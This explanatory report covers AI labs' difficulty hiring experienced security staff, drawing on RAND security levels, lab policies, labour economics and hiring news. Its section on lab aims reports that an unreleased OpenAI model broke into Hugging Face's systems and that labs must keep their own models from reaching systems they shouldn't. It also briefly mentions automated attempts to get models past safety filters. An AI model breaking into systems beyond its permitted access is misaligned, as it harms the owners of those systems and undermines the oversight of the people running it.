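# Recruiting experienced information-security staff into AI labs: the shortage and the programmes meant to ease it

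## What AI labs need to protect, and who does the work

Information security, or infosec, means preventing unauthorised people or programs from reading, altering or disrupting information and the systems that hold it. AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), need a lot of it because a trained model is very valuable and easy to copy once an intruder reaches it. Some labs and some funders of work on AI risk say that people who do this work well are hard to hire. Career advisers, course organisers and fellowship programmes have tried to find or train more of them. Whether those efforts make sense depends partly on what the work involves.

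### What there is to steal or spoil

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, get most of the attention. Anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, concentrated on them partly because they are the product of a lab's spending on computing, data and method. Training had cost an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen copy cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). A thief also escapes the lab's monitoring. Lahav and Nevo, two of the RAND authors, added in a conference talk, *The AI Security Landscape*, that anyone with access to a model can remove many of its safety measures fairly easily.

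Training methods are harder to guard, because a lab can't lock up what its researchers know the way it can lock up a file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design know-how that make one model better than another, and counts 44 ways of stealing them. This knowledge is in code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and an employee can give some of it away in a brief conversation or by leaving a screen in view.

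Labs also hold customer data, which Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists among the company's security priorities alongside its cloud systems. They also run training clusters, the large sets of linked processors on which they build models. An intruder there could alter a model instead of copying it, either to sabotage it or to make it serve someone else. Because of this risk, Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing the traffic its models produce inside its own systems, which caught one rare, harmless glitch.

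Models now write and run code on the cluster during training, so a lab also has to stop its own model from accessing systems it shouldn't. This worry used to be fairly theoretical, but it now takes up a good part of what labs publish about security.

### Who might come for it

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights. They estimated how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Each of RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) corresponds to one class, and each includes all the measures of the levels below it. The right-hand column of the table lists the measures most directly related to staff that RAND would add at each level.

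| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds for the security team |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Basic ability to respond to incidents |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Qualified people available at all times |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Direct experience with state-level attackers; staff from leading organisations |
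| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | More of that experience; the ability to find unknown flaws; authority to refuse compromises |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A continuing search for crucial unknown flaws; probably help from national security agencies |

In the staffing column, RAND asks for experience with state-level attackers starting at SL3, a level meant to stop criminals and insiders. So the demand for people with this unusual experience begins at a lower level than the list of attackers would suggest.

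States are harder to stop than most criminals, partly because they have more zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about and that are therefore very hard to defend against. A good criminal group may find or buy a few. Lahav and Nevo pointed to a Chinese law that obliges any company with a presence in the country to report the zero-days it finds to the government, which gives the state more of them than any single organisation could discover. States may also know attack methods long before they are made public. In 1985 Van Eck published a way of reading information from the electromagnetic radiation that digital equipment gives off, a technique several governments had used since the Second World War. A defender facing a state therefore has to plan for methods that nobody outside an intelligence service has heard of. To deal with this, RAND calls for redundancy,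 with two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to write requirements for AI data centres at that level.

These levels are a synthesis of expert opinion. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels, where the stakes are highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, in which case a lab needs a very good conventional security team. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, in which case no amount of hiring would close the gap. The case for recruiting rare specialists depends on the truth being somewhere between these views, which seems the most plausible position, though nobody has tested it in public.

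### What the labs say they aim for

Anthropic has published the most detail. In May 2025 it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, whose security half aims to leave the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted state campaigns. It excludes states that target the company specifically and "sophisticated" insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. ASL-3 therefore looks like an incomplete version of RAND's SL3, since RAND counts insider theft as one of the main things SL3 should prevent. The standard came with more than 100 new controls and an expectation that 5 to 10 percent of employees would work on security. Anthropic reported 5.2 percent, counting "security-adjacent" roles, but that figure doesn't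 show how many of those people had ever faced a state-level attacker.

Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy behind ASL-3 in February. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old version committed the company to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability threshold. The July revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps a promise to "maintain or improve" the ASL-3 protections. For models that could automate the work of large research teams, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to doing so alone. It argues that if a careful lab stopped while others went on, the least careful labs would set the pace. It does commit to delaying if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead.

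Anthropic sets out its own plans in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals last updated on 19 October 2026. The main security goal is a broad hardening of internal systems by July 2027, and the October update added the physical security of data centres. In May, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, early discussions had left the company sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of such networks and planned to run some models inside them soon, though it had put little work into the physical controls they would need. Anthropic's own advice calls for SL4 once models can automate top-tier research, which it thinks its models could plausibly do as early as the start of 2027, months before its hardening deadline.

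OpenAI's recent statements are harder to place on RAND's scale because none of the three names the class of attacker that its controls should be able to stop, and much of the work is meant to keep a model in as well as keep intruders out. By August 2026 one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and tests of a different model, Astra, suggested it might find and exploit serious flaws without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stronger protection and encryption of weights, isolated test environments and more monitoring. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described tighter isolation of its research clusters and admitted to "great cost and delays to frontier research". The same day, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite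 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the document that ties safeguards to model capabilities. By Astra's release in September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had added the encryption of checkpoints, the copies of a model that a lab saves during training.

The clearest published minimum is protection against most attackers short of a determined state, with protection against states as a goal. A lab needs a large, competent team to meet the minimum, and people who are harder to find to defend against states.

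### The jobs

The work divides into roughly seven kinds of job, though in a small team one person may hold two or three of them.

- Security engineering is the building work. An advert for Anthropic's *Senior Software Security Engineer* asks for someone to divide up the networks of large AI clusters, encrypt data, and secure the pipelines that turn code into running software.
- Detection and response staff collect activity logs, write the rules that raise an alarm, and throw intruders out. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic also had them setting traps, including fake model weights.
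- Identity and access specialists decide who can touch what, and for how long.
- Hardware and data-centre security covers guards, searches for listening devices, the sourcing of trustworthy equipment and, at SL4, physical limits on how fast data can leave a machine.
- Insider-risk work deals with employees whom an attacker has bribed, blackmailed or placed in the company as job applicants. It draws on investigation and personnel vetting as much as on computing.
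- Red-teamers attack their own employer, with permission, to find what the others missed.
- Leaders choose what to fix first and argue for it. RAND's experts could not agree whether a lab must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. Someone has to settle that question with researchers who want access.

A lab needs most of these at once to protect a single file. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes on a cluster and a researcher wants to run an experiment on them. Under the access system Anthropic describes, the researcher presents a physical security key, gives a reason and waits for a second person to approve temporary access. Ideally, security engineers will have built an interface that lets the researcher use the weights but not copy them. They may also cap outgoing traffic, a control Anthropic calls experimental. Stealing two terabytes takes about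 four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but more than eighteen days under a cap of ten megabits per second.

But the cap only slows a theft, which is no use unless somebody in detection notices the traffic and acts. It does nothing against a person who walks out with the drives, which is a problem for data-centre security. If an attacker has bribed both the researcher and the approver, every request will look legitimate. A red-teamer may also find that someone left a second copy on a badly protected test machine months ago, which would let an attacker bypass all of these controls. RAND makes the general point that strength against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. Total headcount is therefore a poor guide for hiring, because a lab with thirty excellent cloud engineers is still exposed to insiders if nobody there understands insider risk.

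These jobs are easy to confuse with alignment research and with selling AI-based security tools. Alignment research tries to make models behave as their developers intend, while AI-based security tools apply models to the ordinary problem of defending companies. Lahav and Nevo prefer a broad definition of "AI security" that includes both "security for AI" and "AI for security", which is reasonable for building a field. For questions about recruitment, it is more useful to define AI security narrowly, as the security of AI models and of the computers, data and people around them.

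Security work overlaps with alignment research. An engineer who builds a sealed environment for an untrusted model is doing security work and also helping alignment researchers. The term "red-teaming" is especially confusing because labs also use it for attempts to talk a model past its safety filters. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons of such attempts, but these involved filters against biological-weapons questions and are not evidence about people who break into networks.

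### Three things "shortage" could mean

When a lab says it cannot find security staff, it may be describing any of three situations, and they call for different remedies.

There may be too few security specialists, in which case more people would need to enter the field. Retraining software engineers or AI researchers in security would be an obvious response. Automation might also help, since OpenAI expects models to drive most security work soon.

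There may be plenty of people but too few with the right experience. A course can teach someone how access controls work, but it is much less clear that it can provide the practice against state-level attackers that RAND asks for at SL3 and SL4. The most capable states rarely mount their largest operations, and the national security experts RAND consulted said that most of those they knew of never became public. Few defenders can ever have worked on one. If experience is what's missing, more graduates will not relieve the shortage for years.

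Alternatively, the experienced people may exist but not be joining labs. They may never have considered it, or distrust the companies, or be content where they are. In that case, training more people would not address the problem. Talent routing might help, which means finding people who already have the experience and steering them towards AI security jobs through advice, events, introductions or short courses. Better offers from the labs might also help.

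An unfilled post looks the same from outside in each case. The situations can also overlap, so a lab might hire cloud engineers easily but search for a year for someone who has tracked a foreign intelligence service through a network.

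## Economic analysis of why experienced people are scarce

A shortage of workers normally ends without planning. Employers who can't fill their posts raise pay, which attracts newcomers, and after some years hiring gets easier. In *Hackers Wanted*, Libicki, Senty and Pollak (2014) applied this reasoning to the American market for security staff and concluded that the shortage would probably solve itself. They expected this to take longer for upper-tier professionals, the people who can find hidden flaws or detect the most capable intruders. An AI lab needs these people to keep out state hackers.

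RAND published the study in June 2014. The researchers reviewed earlier policy reports, most of which assumed there was a shortage. They interviewed people at five US government organisations, five educational institutions, two security companies and one defence firm, plus one outside expert, and compared the answers with economists' work on labour markets. Fourteen sets of interviews is a small sample, and the questions were starting points for conversation, so the answers can't be treated as survey results. Much of the study also concerns civil-service pay limits, which labs don't have.

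### How the market should adjust

In RAND's account, few employers complained of a shortage before 2007, and security staff earned about as much as people with similar education and skills. Employers suddenly wanted many more security staff after the cyberattacks on Estonia and the news that Chinese hackers had got into Pentagon computers. The researchers suspected that alarm drove some of this demand, because reported data breaches seemed to have declined in recent years.

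Training takes years, so at first employers bid for more or less the same people. Pay rose a lot, but the number of workers grew only a little. Higher pay should then attract students and people from neighbouring fields, while universities add courses. Once the newcomers are trained, pay should fall back somewhat, though RAND expected it to stay above its 2007 level. This assumes that demand jumps once and then stops rising.

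The supply of computing graduates can be slow to respond to demand. The average North American computer science department had about 400 students at the height of the dot-com boom, 200 in 2007 and 300 in 2012, and the number of graduates followed the same pattern about two years later. Students who enrolled because of the boom graduated around 2004, when the job market was much worse. Employers are also slow to respond. RAND cites an estimate that hiring skilled staff costs 12 times as much as hiring unskilled staff, so a firm may hold off on hiring if it thinks the extra demand could fade. If enough firms do this, pay rises gradually and levels off instead of rising sharply and then falling.

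This section uses "shortage" in RAND's sense, which is narrower than the one in most complaints about hiring. It means a growing difficulty in finding and keeping qualified people at a wage employers think reasonable. An employer willing to pay more could usually find someone.

### How far pay has to rise

The size of the pay rise depends on two elasticities. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which the number of available workers grows when pay goes up 1 percent. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which employers cut the number of posts when pay goes up 1 percent, written as a positive number. A textbook chapter, *Chapter 3 Quantification*, derives a rule for small shifts in demand:

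*percentage rise in pay = percentage shift in demand ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)*

In a hypothetical market with 1,000 specialists, employers decide they want 10 percent more at current pay. The demand elasticity is 0.5, and the supply elasticity is 0.1 because almost nobody can qualify in time. Pay therefore rises by 10 ÷ 0.6, or about 17 percent. The number of specialists grows by only 1.7 percent, to 1,017, and employers give up on the other 83 posts because pay is now too high. The total wage bill rises by about 19 percent, and nearly all of the increase goes to people who were already in the field.

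With a supply elasticity of 2, pay rises by 10 ÷ 2.5, or 4 percent, and employers get 80 more specialists. Both cases could describe the same market, the first a year after the shift and the second a decade later. The rule is an approximation and is inaccurate for large shifts. If both elasticities stay constant at the lower values, doubling demand would more than triple pay.

None of these studies measured how much the supply of senior security professionals responds to pay, but there is evidence for a comparable group, researchers. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American wage data to study the effects of increased government spending on research. A significant part of the extra money went into higher wages, because most research spending is salaries and the supply of researchers responds weakly to pay. Security differs from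 science in many ways, but both depend on skills that take years to build.

The rule also describes a single jump in demand, while demand for security has kept changing. Economists at RAND studied this problem in the 1950s. Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958), in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, asked in what sense a shortage of such people could exist. Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, assumed that pay rises in proportion to the number of vacancies. He found that if demand never stops growing, vacancies rise towards a fixed number and stay there, while pay keeps rising but never catches up with demand. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, called this a "dynamic shortage".

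A long-running shortage can occur in a market that works well. Suppose demand grows by 100 posts a year and each $10,000 rise in pay narrows the gap between posts and people by 50. Pay must then rise by $20,000 a year just to stop the gap from widening. If employers raise annual pay by $50 each year for every vacancy in the market, it takes 400 standing vacancies to produce that rise. If they react twice as fast, it takes only 200, but pay must still rise by $20,000 a year. The result holds even when supply is growing, provided demand grows faster.

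### Why the upper tier is different

RAND found that most of the difficulty was in recruiting the top 1 to 5 percent of the workforce. Employers had little trouble finding people for system administration, compliance testing and routine fixes of known flaws. One large government employer counted four of its 600 security staff as upper tier, and an official there thought that number could at most triple under ideal conditions. An intelligence agency defined the upper tier more broadly, as about the top 10 percent.

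These people could often earn more than $200,000 to $250,000 a year in 2014, and one company mentioned $300,000. The most valuable were typically in their thirties and combined technical talent with experience of running teams and persuading colleagues to accept inconvenient precautions. A lab's security leaders need this combination too.

This kind of experience is hard to gain quickly. Assante and Tobey, two writers on the security workforce whom RAND cites, estimate that a capable professional needs 10,000 hours of practice or more, which is about five years of full-time work. RAND considered moving promising technicians into management early to see who could do both, but noted that the technical teams lose good people and some of those who move turn out to be poor managers. It concluded that drastic steps to increase the number and quality of security professionals would take another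 five to ten years to produce results.

### Spotting talent and training it

Employers also struggle to recognise the people they want. RAND heard that security credentials are only weakly related to competence, and a manager in one of the reports it reviewed complained that his personnel department couldn't tell good candidates from bad ones. Hiring mistakes matter little for routine work, where an average hire is good enough, but they matter much more for tracing an intruder or attacking one's own systems, where the gap between average and excellent is large.

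Several employers had decided that curiosity about how things work, and how they can fail, was a better guide to candidates than a degree. Only half of the US Air Force's cyber weapons instructors had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, had 80 people recruiting full-time, another 300 recruiting as an extra duty and some 1,500 more involved in the process. Fewer than 1 percent of its posts stayed vacant for long. A lab can't match that effort, and one without a strong security team also has nobody to judge the first few applicants.

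Better searching could also enlarge the pool. At one university in the study, a third of the students came from an area with 1 percent of the national population. Talent is presumably spread more evenly than that, so RAND guessed that a nationwide search might increase the number of potential upper-tier specialists tenfold, though it acknowledged that this rested on two data points. People found this way would still need years of practice.

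Large organisations dealt with the shortage by training their own staff. A defence contractor with roughly 100,000 employees, half of them scientists or engineers, put thousands through a two-week course. It gave the most talented of them further education, ending in six to nine months of focused training, and this produced about 2,000 security professionals. The NSA hired 80 percent of its recruits at entry level and trained some of them for up to three years, which was practical because few people left.

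Small employers have good reason not to copy this. Suppose a company spends $100,000 teaching an engineer to trace intruders, and other firms will then pay that engineer $50,000 a year more. The company must either match their offers, which gives the engineer the return on the training, or lose the engineer to a competitor that paid nothing for it. Training pays better when much of what people learn is useful only to the employer that trained them, such as knowledge of an agency's own systems. AI labs fall between these two cases. They are far smaller than the contractor and compete with one another for staff, but they have plenty of technical employees to choose from, and some knowledge of how a particular training cluster works is of little use elsewhere. In-house training is probably a reasonable way for them to fill ordinary security posts, though it won't quickly produce people with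 experience of defending against state attackers.

### Can't the labs just pay more?

One view is that AI labs face no shortage of experienced security staff and are just reluctant to pay the going rate. There are only a few labs, and they are rich. The government agencies that complained most to RAND could pay about $155,000 at the top of the normal civil-service scale, while Anthropic's website advertises a security engineering job at $320,000 to $405,000 before equity. A lab that hired fifty upper-tier people at $500,000 each would spend $25 million a year, less than a third of what it reportedly cost to train GPT-4.

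For a single lab this objection is mostly right. A lab that improves its offer can recruit from every bank, cloud company and rival lab, so the supply of people to that lab is much more elastic than the supply to the market as a whole. Security experience also seems to transfer. *AI security*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the work as still similar to conventional infosec in its methods and mindset. If one lab needs twenty people and other employers don't react, higher pay should get it most of them.

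When other employers do react, labs end up bidding against each other and against banks and governments. Supply elasticity is then near 0.1 again, and most of the extra money goes to people already in the field. In Arrow's model, higher pay in one market also draws people out of related ones, so pay usually rises in those markets even if demand there hasn't. NSA veterans, for example, were getting offers of about double their salaries, and some of those who left went to government contractors, so the government ended up paying about twice as much for the same skills.

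In the short run, then, outbidding other employers moves specialists between jobs but adds hardly any to the total. If a lab hires a specialist from a company where little is at stake, the world may well be safer. The gain is much less clear if the specialist comes from another lab, or from an agency that would otherwise help labs defend themselves.

Talent routing, like higher pay, moves experienced people without creating any, so its supporters can't object to higher pay on the grounds that it only reshuffles the workforce. They need to show that advice and introductions reach people whom money doesn't, or reach them sooner. A scheme that adds to supply has a different problem, because it takes time to work. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, posed the corresponding choice for governments that want more research.

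Higher pay may not attract everyone. Economists assume that each person has a minimum acceptable wage, which falls if the job is attractive in other ways and rises if it isn't. The NSA kept many of its veterans, despite those offers of doubled pay, because they could do work there that they couldn't do anywhere else. Someone who distrusts AI companies, or thinks their products dangerous, would have a high minimum and might not accept any wage. Labs could also lose candidates who suspect that management will overrule them whenever security slows research. RAND didn't study AI labs, so its findings don't show how common these attitudes are.

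Location is easier to document. The NSA, the US military's Cyber Command and the CIA are all in Maryland or Virginia, and RAND expected security professionals to concentrate there and in Washington. A lab would probably find many of the Americans with experience of state-level attackers in this area. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026), an advert for a senior post, lists San Francisco, New York and Seattle. Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026) includes Washington, but the job is on-site. A specialist with a family in Maryland might turn down the senior post at almost any salary, so opening an office nearby could help recruitment more than offering another $50,000.

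A lab can also reduce the number of these people it needs. RAND pointed out that strict limits on what users can access and which programs can run would let ordinary staff do some of the work of upper-tier specialists who hunt for intruders. Having this substitute makes demand for the specialists more elastic. If demand elasticity rises from 0.5 to 2 and supply elasticity stays at 0.1, then under the pay rule a 10 percent shift in demand raises pay by about 5 percent instead of 17. But tighter controls slow the lab's researchers down, as OpenAI found when it isolated its research clusters.

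### Whether the forecast came true

Libicki and colleagues advised against large new training programmes. They argued that better technology might reduce demand before the programmes produced results, leaving too many highly trained people with narrow skills who could have been more useful elsewhere. Their full report gives the example of an American born in 1945 who is in seventh grade when the Soviet Union launches Sputnik. He hears that the country urgently needs engineers, earns a master's degree in aeronautical engineering around 1969, and then faces the layoffs of the early 1970s. In the same report, they concede that their advice to let events take their course "may well have been in error" if demand kept rising.

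The forecast assumed that demand would not keep rising, but it did, and AI labs now add to it. This doesn't show that higher pay fails to increase the supply of experienced people. Someone who was 18 in 2008, when the American government began its first big push for security education, is now about 36, so the people attracted by the first wave of higher pay should be reaching the upper tier about now.

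Pay is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Prices have risen by more than a third since 2014, so the $300,000 that one company then mentioned for top professionals is worth over $400,000 today. Anthropic's advertised salary range for a security engineer tops out at about that level. If upper-tier pay had risen far faster than prices, one might expect a rich lab to offer more. But the advert may be for people below the upper tier, and it leaves out equity, which could be worth more than the salary. Nobody publishes a pay series for the upper tier alone, so whether the market for these people has adjusted is unknown. Most likely, supply has grown, as RAND expected, but demand has grown faster.

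The warning about training too many people is, if anything, stronger now. RAND worried that closed devices and cloud services would make specialists redundant, and AI models that do security work threaten the same jobs more directly. Timing is also a problem, because RAND estimates that a training drive that began today would produce results between 2031 and 2036, years after the earliest date Anthropic gives for models that could automate top-tier research. To defend against states in the next few years, labs will have to rely mainly on people who are already experienced.

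## What employers and funders report about hiring

Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, began looking for a full-time security expert in February 2018. The expert would assess which security measures were feasible and how well they would deter attackers, help grantees adopt them, and build a field of security specialists concerned with global catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics or a disaster caused by AI. Two Open Philanthropy staff members, Zabel and Muehlhauser, wrote in a 2019 forum post about security careers that they had not found anyone.

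Few employers describe a failed search in public, and fewer explain what they think went wrong, so the post is unusually good evidence about one vacancy. How far it applies to AI labs depends on which of the reasons came from the security market and which came from Open Philanthropy's position.

### Why one funder couldn't hire

The table lists the reasons from the 2019 post on the left and, on the right, a judgement about whether each would now hold for a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

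| Reason given in 2019 | For a large lab today |
|---|---|
| In a "seller's market", top people cost a lot of money and time to attract | Still applies |
| Candidates could run large teams elsewhere on six- or seven-figure pay | Applies less, since a lab can offer the same |
| The job would bring little prestige or career advantage | No longer applies |
| The job matched no standard role, which puts off cautious candidates | Mostly doesn't apply |
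| The funder knew too little about security to attract and judge candidates | Applies only to a lab without a strong security team |
| The expert would see secrets and learn where systems were weak | Applies more strongly |
| Organisations that depended on the funder might feel obliged to work with its expert | Doesn't apply |

Prestige has changed the most. In 2018, joining a big technology company would have done more for a security specialist's career than advising a grant-maker. SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* reports that OpenAI has since recruited the head of security at Palantir, a data-analysis firm with many government customers. The person who writes tl;dr sec, a well-known security newsletter, joined OpenAI in 2026 and said that eliminating whole classes of software flaw felt achievable there as it never had before.

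The labs' jobs are also easier to recognise. Open Philanthropy wanted one person to be analyst, adviser and field-builder at once. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, a guide for candidates, describes nine security specialisms, ranging from firmware to incident investigation. Engineers who apply go through a coding exercise, a system-design exercise, a presentation of a past project, two days of interviews, and reference checks. Zabel and Muehlhauser had no comparable hiring process. They hoped more people who shared their concerns would enter security, partly so that they would have advisers they trusted to assess other candidates.

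Caution about secrets has become a bigger obstacle to hiring. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock-market listing, warned that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and would continue to do so. Anthropic also warned that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they joined. Vetting takes time and rules people out, so a lab could have plenty of capable applicants and still struggle to find enough that it trusts, a problem that more training courses would not ease.

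Most of the seven reasons concern a small organisation outside the field offering an unusual job. The post is fairly good evidence that experienced people had many better offers in 2018, but it can't show that a rich lab would have failed to hire the same candidates.

### What the labs told others

The closest thing to testimony from the labs themselves is second-hand. In 2023, 80,000 Hours' *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* justified the new recommendation partly by citing conversations with people at important organisations, particularly AI labs, who often said that security roles were very important but difficult to fill. The announcement didn't specify which labs or kinds of job they meant, how long posts stayed open, or whether too few people applied, the applicants were weak or good ones turned the job down.

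Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, said in an interview that year that "security hiring is a nightmare" (reprinted in part in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI*, 2025). He was responding to the objection he heard most often, that many security experts already exist and AI companies should just hire the best. He had once asked a security professional to look out for possible candidates. The person laughed and said that everyone asked for that, and that all the good people already had exciting, very well-paid jobs in which they barely had to work.

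The story is about Open Philanthropy's search, so it adds little independent evidence to what Zabel and Muehlhauser had written four years earlier. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed that recruiting from the mainstream clearly wasn't working but said he didn't know why, which is a fair description of what was known in 2023.

Karnofsky thought AI might one day become so important that labs could hire all the best security people, though he said they weren't even close to that. He also argued that a company can't add good security at the last moment, because its habits and systems take years to build. If so, a lab should hire well before it faces its most dangerous attackers, even if hiring will be easier later.

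When 80,000 Hours interviewed Nova DasSarma in 2022, DasSarma was Anthropic's lead systems architect, responsible both for the company's security and for getting as much useful computation as possible out of its machines. Having one person responsible for both suggests that the operation was small. DasSarma described a bottleneck in the engineering needed to run very large experiments, where much of the talent worked outside AI safety. This was not a complaint about security hiring, although the two kinds of work overlap.

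When asked, DasSarma said that some people wrongly thought themselves unsuited to Anthropic. The company wanted self-directed people who learned quickly, DasSarma said, and a strong software engineer could pick up the machine learning. Engineers who had ruled themselves out already had the main skill, so advice might have been enough to get them to apply.

The security writer Bruce Schneier was more optimistic in an earlier interview in the same collection. When Wiblin asked whether a company in Google DeepMind's position could practically hire good people and harden itself against a government, Schneier said it certainly could. He said Google employed a lot of security staff and had done a great deal of work after intrusions by both China and the NSA, and he thought it was probably now secure against most attacks by states. He also said that the United States alone had hundreds of thousands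 of unfilled security jobs. These claims are compatible, because one attractive employer can hire well in a tight market.

### Hiring in 2025 and 2026

The Information reported in August 2025 that security executives had long complained of a shortage of people with the right experience for stressful jobs that can cause burnout. Some had begun to use AI instead of recruiting, and one large IT company had cut half of its incident-response team after automating routine work.

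*One job that is growing in the AI era?*, in The Indian Express, describes a frantic market for senior security staff by May 2026. A headhunter at Heidrick & Struggles, which recruits for very large companies, said that roles he used to see once a year now came up every week. Pay packages of $7 million or $8 million for security executives were becoming more common. The head of another search firm said that requests for highly technical security executives had risen five- to sevenfold since the previous autumn and that his firm was turning clients away. Lea Kissner, LinkedIn's head of security, said that mid-level engineers were also asking for more money and more interesting work. Kissner's account deserves more weight than the headhunters' because Kissner has to fill these posts and earns no commission on them.

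Yet the same article describes Brian Gaudenti, an engineer who had spent more than ten years detecting and investigating attacks. He left a large technology company in November 2025 and at first struggled to find work. He used AI tools to build some software, added it to his portfolio and was hired in April to set up security at an AI start-up. One case proves little, but it is consistent with employers competing for a particular mix of skills while passing over people who look qualified on paper.

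None of these accounts comes from a lab, and no lab's head of security seems to have said publicly in 2025 or 2026 that hiring was hard. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, the company's deputy head of security, was concerned with the capacity of its security processes rather than recruitment. He wrote that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, with Claude writing about 80 percent of it, and that security reviews had to keep up.

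Companies' silence about hiring difficulties isn't evidence that hiring is easy. A company that announced it couldn't fill its intrusion-detection posts would be showing attackers where its defences may be weak. Heads of security also have little reason to tell customers or investors that they are short of staff.

The hires that labs announce suggest they can attract very senior people. Clinton became Anthropic's first head of security in April 2023 after more than a decade at Google, where he had most recently worked on defending the Chrome browser's infrastructure against advanced attackers, according to Databricks' *Jason Clinton*. Karnofsky's "nightmare" interview was published three months later. Anthropic later put Vitaly Gudanets above Clinton. Gudanets had run security at Netflix and before that had been a vice-president of security engineering at Google, Hill reported in *Anthropic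 Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix*. When Gudanets was hired, Anthropic was recruiting widely for incident response and cloud security, The Stack noted.

Labs have also had some success recruiting from intelligence and law enforcement. In August 2025, OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Anthropic has hired people from American intelligence to watch for risks among its own staff. Dagens PS's *AI-jättarna slåss om oväntad kompetens*, a Swedish article citing figures from Fortune, reports that Anthropic recruited nine people to counter-intelligence roles in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI recruited nine in 2025 and 22 in the same part of 2026. Counter-intelligence is only part of lab security, covering mostly insider risk and espionage, and someone who has spent a career catching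 spies may know little about securing a training cluster. Still, people with direct experience of hostile states are among those RAND thought a lab would need, and some are clearly willing to join.

The Straits Times' *Help wanted* (November 2026) quotes Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a risk-management firm, as saying that AI companies had "snapped up a lot of security talent". But he also said that demand exceeded the supply of people with relevant experience. Most of the counter-intelligence jobs paid between $200,000 and $500,000. Karnofsky's forecast that labs would one day be able to hire the best looks closer to coming true than it did in 2023, at least for leaders and former intelligence officers.

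Announced hires have the opposite bias to stories of failed searches, because companies publicise the people they hired and frustrated recruiters remember the candidates who turned them down. If Anthropic wanted 33 counter-intelligence staff in 2026, it had no shortage of them, but if it wanted 60, it had a serious one. Outsiders can't tell which is true because labs don't publish how many posts they opened in each specialism, how long those posts stayed open or how many people refused an offer.

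### Does it help if the recruit cares about catastrophe?

Funders and career advisers also argue that a security professional who cares about catastrophic risk will do the job better than an equally skilled one who doesn't. According to 80,000 Hours in 2023, many of the organisations it spoke to wanted security staff with this concern.

Zabel and Muehlhauser expected these recruits to focus more on defending against states and on security problems related to AI alignment. They also thought the recruits were more likely to be accustomed to making explicit forecasts and cost-effectiveness estimates, which would help them work with colleagues who think that way. Jarrah Bloomfield, who wrote 80,000 Hours' career review of information security, argued more generally that standard security advice serves companies that want to protect profits and satisfy regulators, so someone has to adapt it for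 an organisation whose main concern is harm to the rest of the world.

A reader of the review found this surprising and saw that much of the career advice depended on it, because organisations concerned with AI could hire ordinary professionals if those professionals could do the work. The reader asked why an organisation couldn't tell them what it was most worried about and how its needs differed from the norm.

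The writer replied that security is complicated and hard to measure, so staff constantly have to use judgement, and good judgement depends on understanding what the organisation is for. In the first of two examples, a company with altruistic aims hired contractors to reduce the risk of an attack that would stop its work. The company explained its motives clearly, but the contractors wrote the kind of policies that reassure business customers, and told staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale. In the second, the head of security at a large technology company discussed what the theft of a powerful model might do to the world, and suggested that AI labs buy cyber-insurance. The writer objected that insurance wouldn't stop a foreign government from using a stolen model on its own citizens. The executive agreed, but pointed out that nobody could sue the lab for that.

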